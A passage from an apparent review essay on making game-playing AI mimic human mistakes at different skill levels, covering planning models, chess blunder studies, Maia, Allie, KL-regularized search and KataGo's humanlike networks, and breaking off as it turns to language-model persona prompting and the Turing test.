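Depth here is inferred from the fitted model, as the length of the best sequence in its search. The estimates are four to six moves, which is more than participants say they plan, partly because the model often keeps searching after its choice is settled. When van Opheusden and colleagues let it stop earlier, the estimates fell, but more expert players still planned more deeply.

In one experiment, 30 participants had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time they planned more deeply but did not play better. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns at the 20-second limit, which cancelled out the benefit of deeper planning. So at least within this range, reducing a person's time does not work like lowering an AI's strength setting.

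The researchers also used the model as an opponent with adjustable strength. They took the settings fitted to individual people and varied them by doubling the size of the search, halving the noise or halving the rate of oversights. From these variants they picked 30 opponents, ranging from slightly weaker than the worst human player to slightly stronger than the best. This kind of throttling fits the view, because it adjusts attention and search in a model of a person. But the researchers used the ratings only to provide suitable opponents, and did not test whether each variant made the same kinds of mistakes as people at its level.

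### What a neural network found missing

A model that predicts 40% of moves might be missing something about people, or the remaining moves might be unpredictable. To find out, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma trained neural networks on nearly 11 million games from the mobile app (*Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, 2023). They made the networks larger until the predictions stopped improving, then used the best one to estimate how well any model could predict moves from the position alone.

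The best network predicted 41.7% of moves and the planning model 34.9%. The planning model used a single set of settings for all 1.2 million users this time, which probably explains why it did worse than in the laboratory. On average, the network gave the player's actual move about 1.35 times the probability that the planning model did.

The network was better at predicting strong players than weak ones, because weak players make more errors that follow no visible pattern. An imitation of a weak player can match how often these errors happen, but not where they happen.

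Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma then looked for positions where the model and the network disagreed most. Had they simply looked at the model's wrong predictions, they would mostly have found moves that the network couldn't predict either, such as missed wins and seemingly random moves. The comparison with the network exposed three regular patterns:

- People often open in a corner, especially the upper left one, although this has no strategic benefit.
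- People usually block an immediate threat, but the model often played an attractive attacking move elsewhere.
- People sometimes build or block lines that no longer have room to become four in a row.

The failure to block is the most instructive of these. A blocking move often creates no new pattern for the player who makes it, so it gets a low score, and the model pruned it before the search could show that every other move loses. People's search is limited too, but they do not systematically make this mistake. The researchers took the pruning limit from studies of human planning, but combined with this evaluation it still produced an inhuman blunder, much as a depth limit does in a chess engine.

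The researchers remedied this by changing the evaluation rather than the limits. They gave extra weight to the opponent's immediate threats, so that blocking moves survived the pruning. Together with a bias towards corners in the opening, this closed about a tenth of the gap between the model and the network. Adding the lines without room for four did not help further.

### A narrow search instead of a shallow one

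People may also limit their search in ways that neither a depth limit nor random oversights capture. Amir, Tyomkin and Hart (2022), in *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems*, gave each of 915 online participants a position from a similar game in which X could force a win within three to five moves. Participants could try out moves for both sides on a practice board before answering, so the researchers could see much of their search as well as their answers.

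An efficient search program had to examine 49 positions to solve the easiest puzzle and 97,098 to solve the hardest. The participants tried between 21 and 40 moves on average, whatever the difficulty. Their success rate fell by only a factor of two or three on the hard puzzles.

They did this by concentrating on the lines that ran through their own last move, a habit that Amir and colleagues call a shutter. Participants with a narrow shutter solved 49% of the puzzles, compared with 21% for those with a wide one. However, a narrow shutter also made people more likely to miss winning moves for O than for X. This mistake is a side effect of a method that usually works, as the resource-rational account would predict.

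Amir and colleagues also tried to explain the same moves with a depth-limited search, at depths from one to three. The best version gave the moves people tried an average probability of about 4%, compared with about 11% for the best scoring rule combined with a shutter. Both figures are low because there were many squares to choose from, but the difference is large. A program that examines every move to a depth of three is limited differently from a person who follows one idea for five moves.

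These results partly conflict with the finding that people usually block immediate threats, perhaps because the tasks differed. App users had to defend against a real opponent, while the puzzle solvers knew that X had a win, were looking for it, and had a financial reason to finish quickly. If the task explains the difference, then what people overlook depends on what they are trying to do, and a single fixed rate of oversights would not reproduce that pattern.

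### Novices in unfamiliar games

The four-in-a-row players had at least some practice, whereas *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how people think about a game they have never played. The researchers created 121 board games, nearly all of them new to the participants, by varying the size of the board, the number of pieces needed in a row, and other rules, such as whether the first player to complete a row wins or loses. More than 1,000 people took part in the experiments.

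Their Intuitive Gamer looks only one move ahead. It scores each legal move by the progress it makes towards the player's own goal, the progress it denies the opponent, and its closeness to the centre:

value = 2^(own line) + 2^(opponent's line prevented) + 2^(closeness to centre)

A move's own line is the longest run of adjacent pieces that it creates and that could still become a win. The opponent's line is the run the opponent would get by playing on the same square. Because people tend to care more about attack than defence, a half is subtracted from the opponent's line unless the move stops an immediate win. In a game of four in a row, making a line of three adds 2^3 = 8 to a move's value, and stopping the opponent from making one adds 2^2.5 = 5.7. The model chooses each move with probability proportional to e^value, so if two moves are otherwise equal, it is about ten times as likely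 to make its own line of three as to block the opponent's.

The Expert Gamer follows the model of van Opheusden and colleagues. It searches about five moves deep, adds up its scores over the whole board, and evaluates roughly 500 times as many positions.

In the main test of play, 302 people played 1,808 matches across 40 new games and ordinary tic-tac-toe, and no one played the same game twice. For a typical move, the Intuitive Gamer gave the player's choice about 1.7 times the probability that the Expert Gamer did, and about twice the probability of a random choice. The Expert Gamer, the deeper model, therefore predicted first-time players' moves only slightly better than chance. The Intuitive Gamer was the best component of a mixture of the three models in 37 of the 41 games. It did comparatively badly in tic-tac-toe, where people are not novices, and in some of the games in which completing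 a row loses.

Some of the Expert Gamer's failures show why a strong search is a poor guide to how novices play. It sometimes favoured good moves that would not occur to a beginner. In other positions, its search found that every move loses against perfect play, which left it no basis for preferring one over another. It therefore spread its choices almost evenly, while people kept making sensible-looking moves.

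The two Gamers differ in how they evaluate a position and in how deeply they search, so the comparison of moves does not show that shallower search alone made the difference. In an experiment that comes closer to isolating depth, Collins and colleagues asked 238 people to judge from the rules alone how likely each side was to win. The Intuitive Gamer's simulated games explained 81% of the variation in these judgements between games, about as much as one half of the participants' judgements explained of the other half's, while the Expert Gamer's explained 65%. When the researchers deepened only the Intuitive Gamer's search, it also fitted the judgements less well.

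Later in the games, models with a deeper search predicted people's moves about as well as the Intuitive Gamer. People may find it easier to look ahead when fewer squares are empty. If so, a humanlike limit on search would have to vary with the position, unlike the fixed depth on a chess website.

### What predicts a chess error

If limited time, attention and search explain human mistakes, chess players should make more mistakes when those limits are tighter, and should err most often in positions that require more time, attention or search than they have. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) compared three possible causes of a chess mistake: the player's skill, the time left on the clock and the difficulty of the position.

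They used only endgames with at most six pieces, including kings and pawns, because computers have solved these completely. This let them define a blunder more strictly than an engine's estimate allows, as a move that turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn one into a loss. They collected 24.6 million decisions in which a blunder could matter from about 200 million amateur games on a free chess server, and another 880,000 from top players' tournament games.

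Their main measure of difficulty is very simple. The blunder potential β is the share of the legal moves that are blunders, so it equals the error rate of a player who moves at random. People do much better than that, and a formula with a single constant describes roughly how much better:

blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

Here *c* is how many times more likely a player is to pick any given sound move than any given blunder. The best values were about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. The formula then gives these rates:

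| Share of moves that are blunders | Amateurs (c = 15) | Top players (c = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

Difficulty predicted blunders far better than skill or time did. Anderson and colleagues tested predictions on a set of amateur moves, half of them blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A program that used only measures of difficulty could tell blunders from sound moves with 75% accuracy. Using only the players' ratings gave 55%, and using only the time left gave 53%. Neither improved the prediction once difficulty was included. Players rated 2700 blundered more often in positions where 90% of the possible moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did where 30% were.

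Skill mattered more among people facing exactly the same position. In the 25 positions with the most data, ratings predicted blunders with 62% accuracy, time with 54%, and both together with 63%.

These results give the resource view mixed support. Better players made fewer blunders by about the same proportion at every level of difficulty, as one would expect if all players used the same process and differed only in degree. But the formula would also describe many other kinds of error-prone player, including an otherwise perfect program that makes random errors. It predicts how often people make mistakes in dangerous positions, but not which threats they will overlook.

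In a few common positions, stronger players blundered *more* often than weaker ones. Anderson and colleagues could not explain these blunders as a deliberate strategy, since the player had a forced win and nothing to gain by giving it up. A single skill setting cannot produce such cases. Perhaps the stronger players apply a rule that usually works but fails in these positions, though the study did not test this.

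Time had a surprisingly small effect on blunders. In games where each player had three minutes in total, the blunder rate rose sharply only in about the last ten seconds. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, probably because they were unsure what to do. The data cover simple endgames in very fast games, and lack of time may matter more in complicated positions.

### Speed limits on AlphaStar and OpenAI Five

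In video games, a program can click faster and more precisely than any person, so developers have also capped the speed of their strongest agents to make matches fair.

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a war game in which players control many units at once in real time. In January 2019, DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals 5–0 each. It averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than its opponents, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. DeepMind had based its caps on human play, limiting it to 600 actions per minute over any five seconds and to lower rates over longer periods.

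Critics pointed out that AlphaStar's average rate hid short bursts of well over 1,000 actions per minute during battles. The cap allowed these bursts because 600 actions per minute over five seconds is 50 actions, and the program could use all 50 in two seconds. In a widely read analysis, Aleksi Pietikäinen added that rapid clicking with no effect inflates human totals, while nearly all of AlphaStar's actions in a fight were precise and useful. The cap imitated how often people click, but it did not limit AlphaStar to human accuracy or to the number of things a person can attend to.

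DeepMind tightened the limits for the version it presented in October 2019. It could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, although each could count as up to three in the game's statistics. It also had to move a camera around the map, as people do, whereas the earlier version that won the ten matches could see all its units at once. It still ranked above 99.8% of active players. Professionals who commented on it found its speed fair but some of its strategies very unusual.

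OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. It acted on every fourth frame, which limited it to 450 actions per minute. In 2018, OpenAI raised its reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds, closer to that of a person, and reported no sign that its play had changed. OpenAI attributed the program's strength to teamwork rather than reflexes. The next year, the program beat the reigning world champions.

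The caps therefore made the contests fairer without making the agents play like people in general. The evidence on playing style is testimony, because the developers measured wins and rankings, not whether the agents' mistakes resembled human ones. AlphaStar did resemble people in some ways, but this may be because it first learned from records of human games, not because of the caps. A cap on clicking also doesn't limit planning, attention or judgement, which are the limits that cognitive models use to explain mistakes.

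### Do the limits or the evaluation do the work?

The main objection to this view is that the successful models applied their limits to an evaluation that was already humanlike. Van Opheusden and colleagues chose their patterns by hand, kept those that helped to explain people's moves, and fitted the weights to each player. Such a model may show that a restricted model of a person resembles a person, but it doesn't follow that the same limits would make Stockfish resemble one.

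Chess makes the objection stronger. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether experts mainly search further or recognise more patterns, and *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) takes up this debate in a comment on the four-in-a-row study. Participants in that study knew roughly what a good position looked like from the start, but van Opheusden and colleagues expect that experts in chess and Go also know many patterns that beginners have never learned. If so, a chess beginner would lack knowledge as well as attention and search depth. Limiting an engine's search would not be enough to imitate that beginner, and a developer would also have to change how the engine evaluates positions.

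Supporters of the view can reply that a human evaluation is not sufficient either. The four-in-a-row model predicted people less accurately without tree search or without oversights, and in the laboratory the limits changed as players improved, while the evaluation did not. The Intuitive Gamer also predicted novices better than the deeper model did, even though Collins and colleagues set all three of its weights to 1 instead of fitting them to people's moves. Their evaluation had some human influence, since they took its ingredients from earlier studies and their own experience of such games. But the result is hard to explain if the limits contribute nothing.

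A direct test would put human limits on a superhuman engine without changing its evaluation. The engine would overlook the same piece throughout its search, or follow only the moves connected with its last idea, and researchers would compare its mistakes with those of players at each rating. None of these studies ran such a test. The tests on Stockfish combined an inhuman evaluation with an inhuman limit, so they cannot show which of the two caused the poor match.

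## The view that likeness has to be learned from records of human play

The four-in-a-row researchers started from a theory of how people plan and checked it against people's moves. Other researchers start from the moves themselves, using a method called imitation learning. They treat the mistakes typical of a skill level as a pattern that a model can learn from games played at that level, even if nobody knows what causes the mistakes. If 1300-rated players often overlook a certain kind of pin, that mistake will recur in their games, and a model trained on enough of those games should learn to make it too.

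Players of different levels leave recognisable traces in their moves. Chen and colleagues trained a neural network to score Go moves by the rank of the players who tend to make them, then used it to work out which of 11 ranks a set of games came from. It was right more than 80% of the time with 15 games and 97.5% of the time with 100. This shows that the records contain a great deal of information about skill, but some of the accuracy may reflect only how good the moves were, so it does not prove that each rank has its own kinds of mistakes.

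### How Maia learned human moves

The researchers who tested throttled Stockfish and Leela in 2020 also built an alternative, Maia. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg took the kind of neural network that Leela uses and made three main changes:

- The policy network learned to predict the move a person made, from human games instead of self-play.
- Its input included the previous 12 half-moves as well as the current position.
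- Maia did not search, and always played the policy network's likeliest move.

Maia is a set of nine neural networks, each trained on 12 million Lichess games from a different rating band between 1100 and 1900. Leela can go from random moves to superhuman strength on that many self-play games, so Maia had enough data to become strong. Its networks instead learned to play like the humans in their rating bands.

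The next table gives the results for five of the nine networks, on the same test positions as the throttled engines.

| Trained on players rated | Band matched best | Match rate in that band |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Each network's accuracy peaked at one rating level and fell for players rated above or below it, as McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg require of a humanlike family of players. Maia matched 46% of moves even in its worst pairing, where the 1900 network predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. The best throttled engine did not exceed 46% in any rating band.

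Most of the peaks lie one band above the players the network learned from. This may be because Maia always plays the most likely move, which is roughly what a majority of the band would play, and a majority's choice tends to be a little better than an individual member's.

Maia was about as far ahead of Leela in positions with several good moves as in positions with just one, so its lead did not come only from easy moves such as recaptures. It was also almost always ahead when the human made a mistake, large or small.

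The recent moves added about three percentage points to Maia's accuracy. But letting Maia search just ten lines of play before choosing a move lowered its accuracy by five to ten points, and searching more lines made no further difference.

### One network for all ratings

The nine Maia networks are independent of one another, so they may predict that 1300-rated players will find the right move in some position, that 1400-rated players will blunder, and that 1500-rated players will find the right move again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes the rating categories of the player and the opponent as input. It was trained on 169 million games.

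The probability Maia-2 gave to the correct move rose with every step up in rating in 27% of positions, compared with only 1% for the original Maia networks. The right figure for people is probably not 100%, since Anderson and colleagues found chess positions in which stronger players blunder more often. But 1% suggests that much of the difference between the original networks for neighbouring ratings was noise.

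Maia-2 matched 53.25% of moves on average across three skill groups, against 51.39% for the best single Maia network. This comparison is a little unfair to the older networks, because each had to predict players far from its own band. Compared with the best of the three tested Maia networks for each group, Maia-2 leads by 1.5 percentage points for players rated 1600 to 2000, but by only 0.2 points for those below 1600. Using one network for all skill levels therefore made the predictions more coherent, but not much more accurate for weaker players.

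*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduces Allie, which treats a game as a language model treats a text, with moves in place of words. It was trained on 91 million blitz games, in which each player typically has three to five minutes. Besides the next move, it predicts who will win and how long a person would think. It resigned in 86% of the positions where the human player resigned, and almost never elsewhere.

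Allie also receives the two players' ratings in a different way. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of information inside a network, and training adjusts the numbers. Allie has one embedding for a very weak player, rated 500, and one for a very strong player, rated 3000. A player with any other rating *k* gets a blend of the two:

e(k) = γ × e(weak) + (1 − γ) × e(strong), where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

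For a player rated 1500, γ is 0.6, so the blend is 60% weak and 40% strong. If each rating had its own embedding, the network would have few games to learn each one from and no indication that 1500 and 1505 are nearly the same.

Tang and colleagues prefer categories because people's play does not change in proportion to their rating. But a blend also allows for this, since the rest of the network can respond strongly to a small change in the blend at one rating and weakly at another.

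Lowering *k* is the closest this approach comes to throttling. The network and its knowledge stay the same, but it plays worse because its input describes a weaker player.

The most accurate model so far is Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, published in May 2026. Its design follows the layout of the board, with one unit of input for each of the 64 squares. It uses the same kind of blend as Allie, but between ratings of 0 and 5000. Monroe and colleagues compared it with earlier models on 884,049 positions that Zhang and colleagues had collected from blitz games played in 2022:

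| Model | Human moves matched | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 57.1% | 79 million |
| Allie with search | 55.9% | 355 million |
| Allie without search | 55.7% | 355 million |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 51.6% | 92 million |

The comparison puts Maia-2 at a disadvantage because it learned from slower games with a separate rating scale and receives only the current position. Maia-3 became substantially more accurate when it received the previous seven positions, though adding earlier positions brought no significant gain.

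GPT-3.5, a general language model that OpenAI did not design for chess, did better than two models built to imitate people. This does not count against the view, because GPT-3.5's training text may have contained many records of games.

Nobody knows how much higher the match rate could go. Zhang and colleagues found that doubling Allie's size made little difference, and concluded that the supply of human games was the main limit. Maia-3 then achieved a higher match rate with less than a quarter of Allie's parameters, so Allie's rate was not the maximum. But Maia-3's gains were larger for stronger players, and weak players remain harder to predict.

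Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, looked for the missing information in the game's recent moves and in the clock. Otter, released in August 2026, is a small network that receives the last 20 moves, the time control and the share of the player's time remaining. It matched 55.23% of moves on its own test set of slower games. A version without the moves or the clock matched 47.61%. Adding the moves raised this by 5.24 percentage points, and adding the clock raised it by another 2.38. The gains were similar at every rating level.

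Kumar S reports that Otter scored two points higher than Maia-2, but took Maia-2's figure from the earlier paper instead of running Maia-2 on the same positions. Otter's test also includes the first ten half-moves, which the other tests leave out. The comparison between Otter's own versions is more reliable, and it suggests that some of a player's apparent randomness comes from factors that aren't visible in a single position. But in the endgames that Anderson and colleagues studied, the time left hardly helped to predict blunders. The clock may affect which move people choose more than whether that move is a blunder.

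### When search makes a program more humanlike

Search made Maia worse at predicting human moves, which is odd because people do look ahead. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to the search settings. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had used a standard engine's settings, which are meant to find the strongest move, even if a person would be unlikely to play it.

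Jacob and colleagues instead keep the search close to human play. Let τ(a) be the probability that a network trained on human games gives to move *a*, Q(a) the value that the search finds for the move, and π(a) the probability with which the program finally plays it. The program chooses π to make the following as large as possible:

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a) / τ(a))

The first sum is the average value of the program's moves. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when π and τ are the same and grows as they move apart. The number λ sets the price of departing from human habits. The solution is

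π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

where ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, use a more general rule, which turns into this one when its additional randomness is set to zero.

Suppose people play move A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and the search gives them values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The best move, C, is then the one people play least. With λ = 1, the right-hand side is 0.6 × e^0.4 = 0.895 for A, 0.495 for B and 0.182 for C. Dividing each by their sum gives the first row of probabilities below.

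| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human play (τ) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| λ = 1 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| λ = 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | over 0.99 |

With a high λ, the search barely changes the human probabilities. With a very low λ, the program almost always plays the best move, regardless of how often people play it. With a λ in between, it can favor a move like B, which is fairly good and fairly common.

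In chess and Go, the researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaZero and Leela, which strikes a similar balance less directly. It follows one line of play at a time, and in each position it picks the move with the highest sum of estimated value and a bonus. The bonus is proportional to τ(a) and shrinks as the search returns to the same move. It is scaled by a constant, *c*, so a large *c* keeps the search close to human play. In effect, this search solves the same kind of problem as the formula, but with π and τ swapped in the KL divergence, so the exact probabilities differ.

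Jacob and colleagues added a search of 50 lines to three of the original Maia networks and to a Go network trained on professional games. The table shows the share of human moves each matched.

| Players predicted | No search | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
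| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The last column reproduces the loss that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found, and the middle columns show that it is avoidable. Search helps most with strong players, and the best *c* is lower for them, so their moves depend more on what the search finds. This fits the evidence from four-in-a-row that better players plan more deeply. For 1100-rated players the gain is only 0.2 points, about twice the margin of error, so search is largely unnecessary for imitating a weak player.

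Search changed the program's strength much more than its rate of matching human moves. With some settings, it won over 90% of games against the same network without search and predicted human moves slightly better. This is useful because imitation alone tends to produce players that are too weak at higher skill levels. Jacob and colleagues put the strongest Maia hundreds of Elo points below the people it was meant to copy.

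They also applied the idea to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players move at the same time. There the search did not predict human orders better than pure imitation, but with λ = 0.1 it was equally accurate and scored about 1.4 times as much. Agents trained by self-play were much less accurate. One that started from scratch predicted 29.1% of human orders, and one that started from a human-trained network predicted 37.8%. Starting from human records was therefore not enough to keep an agent humanlike once it began training to win.

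Allie explores more lines on moves where it predicts that a person would think longer, averaging 50 per move. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. They sorted the opponents into rating groups, estimated each program's rating from its results against each group, and measured the gap between that estimate and the group's average rating.

| Program | Average gap (Elo) | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
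|---|---|---|---|
| Allie, search timed to human thinking | 49 | 1196 | 2528 |
| Allie, same amount of search for every move | 80 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, no search | 127 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 146 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, likeliest move, always set to 2500 | 328 | 1799 | 2260 |

Almost all of the timed search's effect was against the strongest players. It raised Allie's performance by nearly 400 points against 2500-rated players, but against 1100-rated players Allie was closer to the right level without any search.

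Yet over the whole test set, both kinds of search raised the match rate by only 0.2 points, from 55.7% to 55.9%. In many games, a few moves decide the result, and those moves have little effect on an average over hundreds of thousands of positions. So two programs can have nearly the same match rate but differ by hundreds of Elo points.

In optional comments after playing Allie, one person praised its "human-reasonable moves" and contrasted them with the absurd mistakes of Stockfish's lowest level. Others complained that it blundered late in the game. All the players knew they were playing a program, so their comments are weak evidence that it could pass for a person.

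### Imitating Go players

The designers of KataGo's weakened versions lacked a good measure of how natural a mistake was. In July 2024 the program's developer released a network that estimates this directly. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, the network learned to predict the moves of players of all ranks and from different historical periods. The page suggests using it in teaching. If two mistakes are equally large, a student might learn more from the one that players of the same rank usually avoid than from one that stronger players would also make.

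KataGo's release notes, *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, show the network's predictions for the same position at three ranks. At 20 kyu, a beginner's rank, it predicts that Black will follow White and play next to White's stone. At 1 dan it predicts moves that make good local shape. At 9 dan it predicts a move at a specific weak point in White's position, and analysis confirms that this is one of the best moves. The notes compare the network, which does not search, to a strong player's first instinct. They warn that it will be less accurate for high-ranked players who can calculate sharply, which is the same pattern as in chess.

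Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, tested the network on 1,000 online games at each rank from 18 kyu to 9 dan. It tended to match players' moves best when set to their rank or one close to it. It matched 40.0% of moves at 16 kyu and 56.3% at 9 dan.

But the network often played too far from the opponent's last move, a flaw that the match rate does not show. Weak Go players tend to answer close to that move. On a scale that combines the horizontal and vertical distances, 16-kyu players moved an average of 6.6 from the previous stone. When Hsueh and Ikeda drew moves from the network's probabilities for that rank, the average was 11.6.

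To correct this, they multiplied the probability of each move by a weight that falls with distance from the last move. In one game between 1-kyu players, White answered a black stone by playing right beside it. The network gave this move a probability of 7.7% and a big move elsewhere on the board 72%. The correction changed these probabilities to 41% and 24%. Overall, the match rate rose by 6.8 points at 16 kyu, but by only 1.5 points at 9 dan.

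KataGo's human-trained network does not take the last few positions as input, which may be why it missed the habit. If so, the correction is a crude version of the move history that helped Maia-3 and Otter. The case also shows that a network can learn from a huge number of games and still miss something obvious to a Go player if its input leaves out the relevant fact.

Chen and colleagues used their strength estimator, a network that scores moves, to control a search. They trained the network by repeatedly drawing a few moves from each rank and adjusting it until the average scores followed the order of the ranks. During the search, the program reduces the bonus for moves whose score is far from the average score of the rank it is imitating. The target ranks ran from 3–5 kyu to 9 dan.

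This program matched 51.33% of human moves in Go, while a search that makes its final choice partly at random matched 42.56%. The program's advantage was 6.7 points for 9-dan players and greatest, at 11.6 points, for the weakest group, where a strong AI has to be throttled most. In chess, the program matched 47.25% of moves and the search matched 40.21%.

A normal, unthrottled search matched 50.35% of human moves in Go, so the estimator added only about one point. Its main benefit was to let the program play at different levels without the loss in likeness that random choices cause. These programs probably all used policy networks trained on the same human games. If so, random errors make play less human even when a program has learned from people.

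A program that matches human moves well in positions people have reached may still not play sensibly over a whole game. Chen and colleagues first trained the estimator only on moves that people had made. That version matched 52.87% of human moves in Go, the highest figure of all, but it won at most 6% of its games against the finished program set to 5 dan, even when its own target was 9 dan. Its search kept reaching moves that hardly ever occur in human games, and the estimator scored these unreliably. The researchers solved the problem by adding random moves to the training data as an extra rank below all the others.

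### The likeliest move or a random draw

An imitation model gives each move a probability, and the developer has to decide how the program uses these probabilities to choose a move. Maia plays the most likely move. Allie normally chooses at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it plays a move with a 20% probability a fifth of the time.

Hsueh and Ikeda compared the two methods by setting KataGo's human-trained network to the approximate ranks of three well-known Go programs and playing 200 games against each. If the network played at the intended strength, it would win about half the games.

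| Opponent | Wins with the likeliest move | Wins with a random draw |
|---|---|---|
| GNU Go, about 8 kyu | 82.5% | 28.0% |
| Pachi, 3 kyu | 97.5% | 38.5% |
| Pachi, 2 dan | 96.0% | 24.5% |

They explain the first column by comparing the likeliest move to a majority vote. Suppose six out of ten players at some rank find the winning move and four choose a losing one. A program that plays the likeliest move will win every time, although a typical player of that rank would lose 40% of the time. The program leaves out mistakes that most players avoid in a given position, but over a whole game those mistakes account for much of a player's weakness.

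Sampling moves from the network's probabilities would fix this if those probabilities were exactly right. But a network that gives slightly too much probability to terrible moves will eventually play one, which can lose the game.

Hsueh and Ikeda therefore compromised by raising each probability to a power ρ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With ρ = 1 this is an ordinary random draw, and as ρ grows it comes closer to always choosing the most likely move. At ρ = 1.2, a choice between 60% and 40% becomes 62% and 38%, while a move with a probability of 1% drops to about 0.4%, so the main effect is to remove rare moves. Together with the correction for distance, ρ values of 1.2, 1.05 and 1.2 brought the win rates against the three programs to 51%, 49% and 48%. The researchers found no rule for choosing ρ in advance, and the opponents were programs, whose ranks are only a rough guide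 to human strength.

Playing the likeliest move has a similar effect in chess, but it can't make up for the lack of search at high levels. According to Jacob and colleagues, the weakest Maia networks appear to outperform the players they imitate, while the strongest one falls short of them. Allie's results are consistent with this. Against players rated 2500, it performed at 2260 when it played the likeliest move and at 2136 when it drew moves at random.

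The choice also makes likeness harder to measure. Suppose 80% of players choose one move in a position and 20% choose another, and a model has learned these probabilities perfectly. If it always plays the likeliest move, it will match 80% of the players. If it draws its moves at random with those probabilities, it will match 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. Always playing the likeliest move therefore scores higher on move matching, even though drawing at random is more like how the players behave as a group. Maia-3's 57.1% was measured on its likeliest moves, so it is little guide to how a version that draws its moves at random would play.

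Hsueh and Ikeda propose an additional measure, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the moves people made. In the same example, a model that correctly predicts 80% and 20% scores 0.61, and one that predicts 60% and 40% scores 0.55. Move matching gives both models the same score because they rank the same move first.

This distinction matters most for blunders. Kumar S reports that Otter systematically underpredicts them and considers this a limitation of all such models, because blunders are rare and have little weight in training. But a model can still get the probabilities of rare moves right. If one player in ten blunders in some position, a well-trained model can give that blunder a probability of 10%, though it will never be the most likely move. Maia-2 usually gave the moves people had made a higher probability than the 1900 Maia network did, and the improvement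 was larger for blunders than for the best moves.

### What the records have to contain

Imitation only works where people have left enough records of their play, labelled with the players' skill levels. Chess and Go have unusually many such records, but most online chess games are fast, so Zhang and colleagues expect slower games, in which people think longer and make fewer mistakes, to be harder to model. A network trained on all 1500-rated players also learns how common each mistake is in the group, but not which mistakes occur together in one player. Some players may be poor at endgames and others at tactics, while a program that samples each move separately could be somewhat poor at both. Monroe and colleagues list several attempts to adapt such models to individual players, including one that needs only a small number of the person's games.

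A model may not need records from every level. Chen and colleagues trained a version of their strength estimator on only the strongest and weakest of their 11 Go ranks. It could still identify all 11 with over 80% accuracy, including the nine left out of training, but it needed 38 games to do so instead of 15. They did not test whether a search guided by this version would make humanlike moves at the missing ranks.

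One suggestion for games with no human records is to train the estimator on games between AlphaZero-style programs of different strengths, which would provide a scale from weak to strong. But in the 2020 tests, partly trained copies of Leela predicted weak human players' moves poorly, so an estimator trained on such games would probably learn the weaknesses of programs rather than those of people.

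## The view that a strong language model can act the part of a weaker person

Most activities lack records as rich as those of chess and Go, but people of every ability write, and large language models learn from an enormous amount of that writing. On the fourth view, a strong model has therefore already learned how weaker people make mistakes, and a user only has to ask the model to imitate them.

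The argument starts from the fact that a language model is first trained to predict the next word of existing text. Suppose the text is a post by a pupil who adds fractions by adding the tops and the bottoms, and so believes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. The model will do better at predicting the post if it predicts 2/5 rather than the right answer. Over billions of pages, it should learn which mistakes go with which kinds of writer.

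There is some evidence for this. According to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), models given only this first stage of training reproduce many of people's typical false beliefs and wrong methods, though usually less often than people do. *MCQ Difficulty Prediction via Modeling Learner Heterogeneity Using Data-Driven Cognitive Profiling* (2026) cites an earlier study by He-Yueya and colleagues, in which models showed graded levels of ability without any further training. Developers later train most models to be correct and helpful assistants. Supporters expect this to change a model's default behaviour, but they expect that the right prompt can still make it act like a novice.

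### Persona prompts in the Turing test

Role-playing has had its most striking success in the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge chats by text with a person and a machine at the same time, then decides which is the person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) analysed 1,023 of these games, each lasting up to five minutes, played by 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online.

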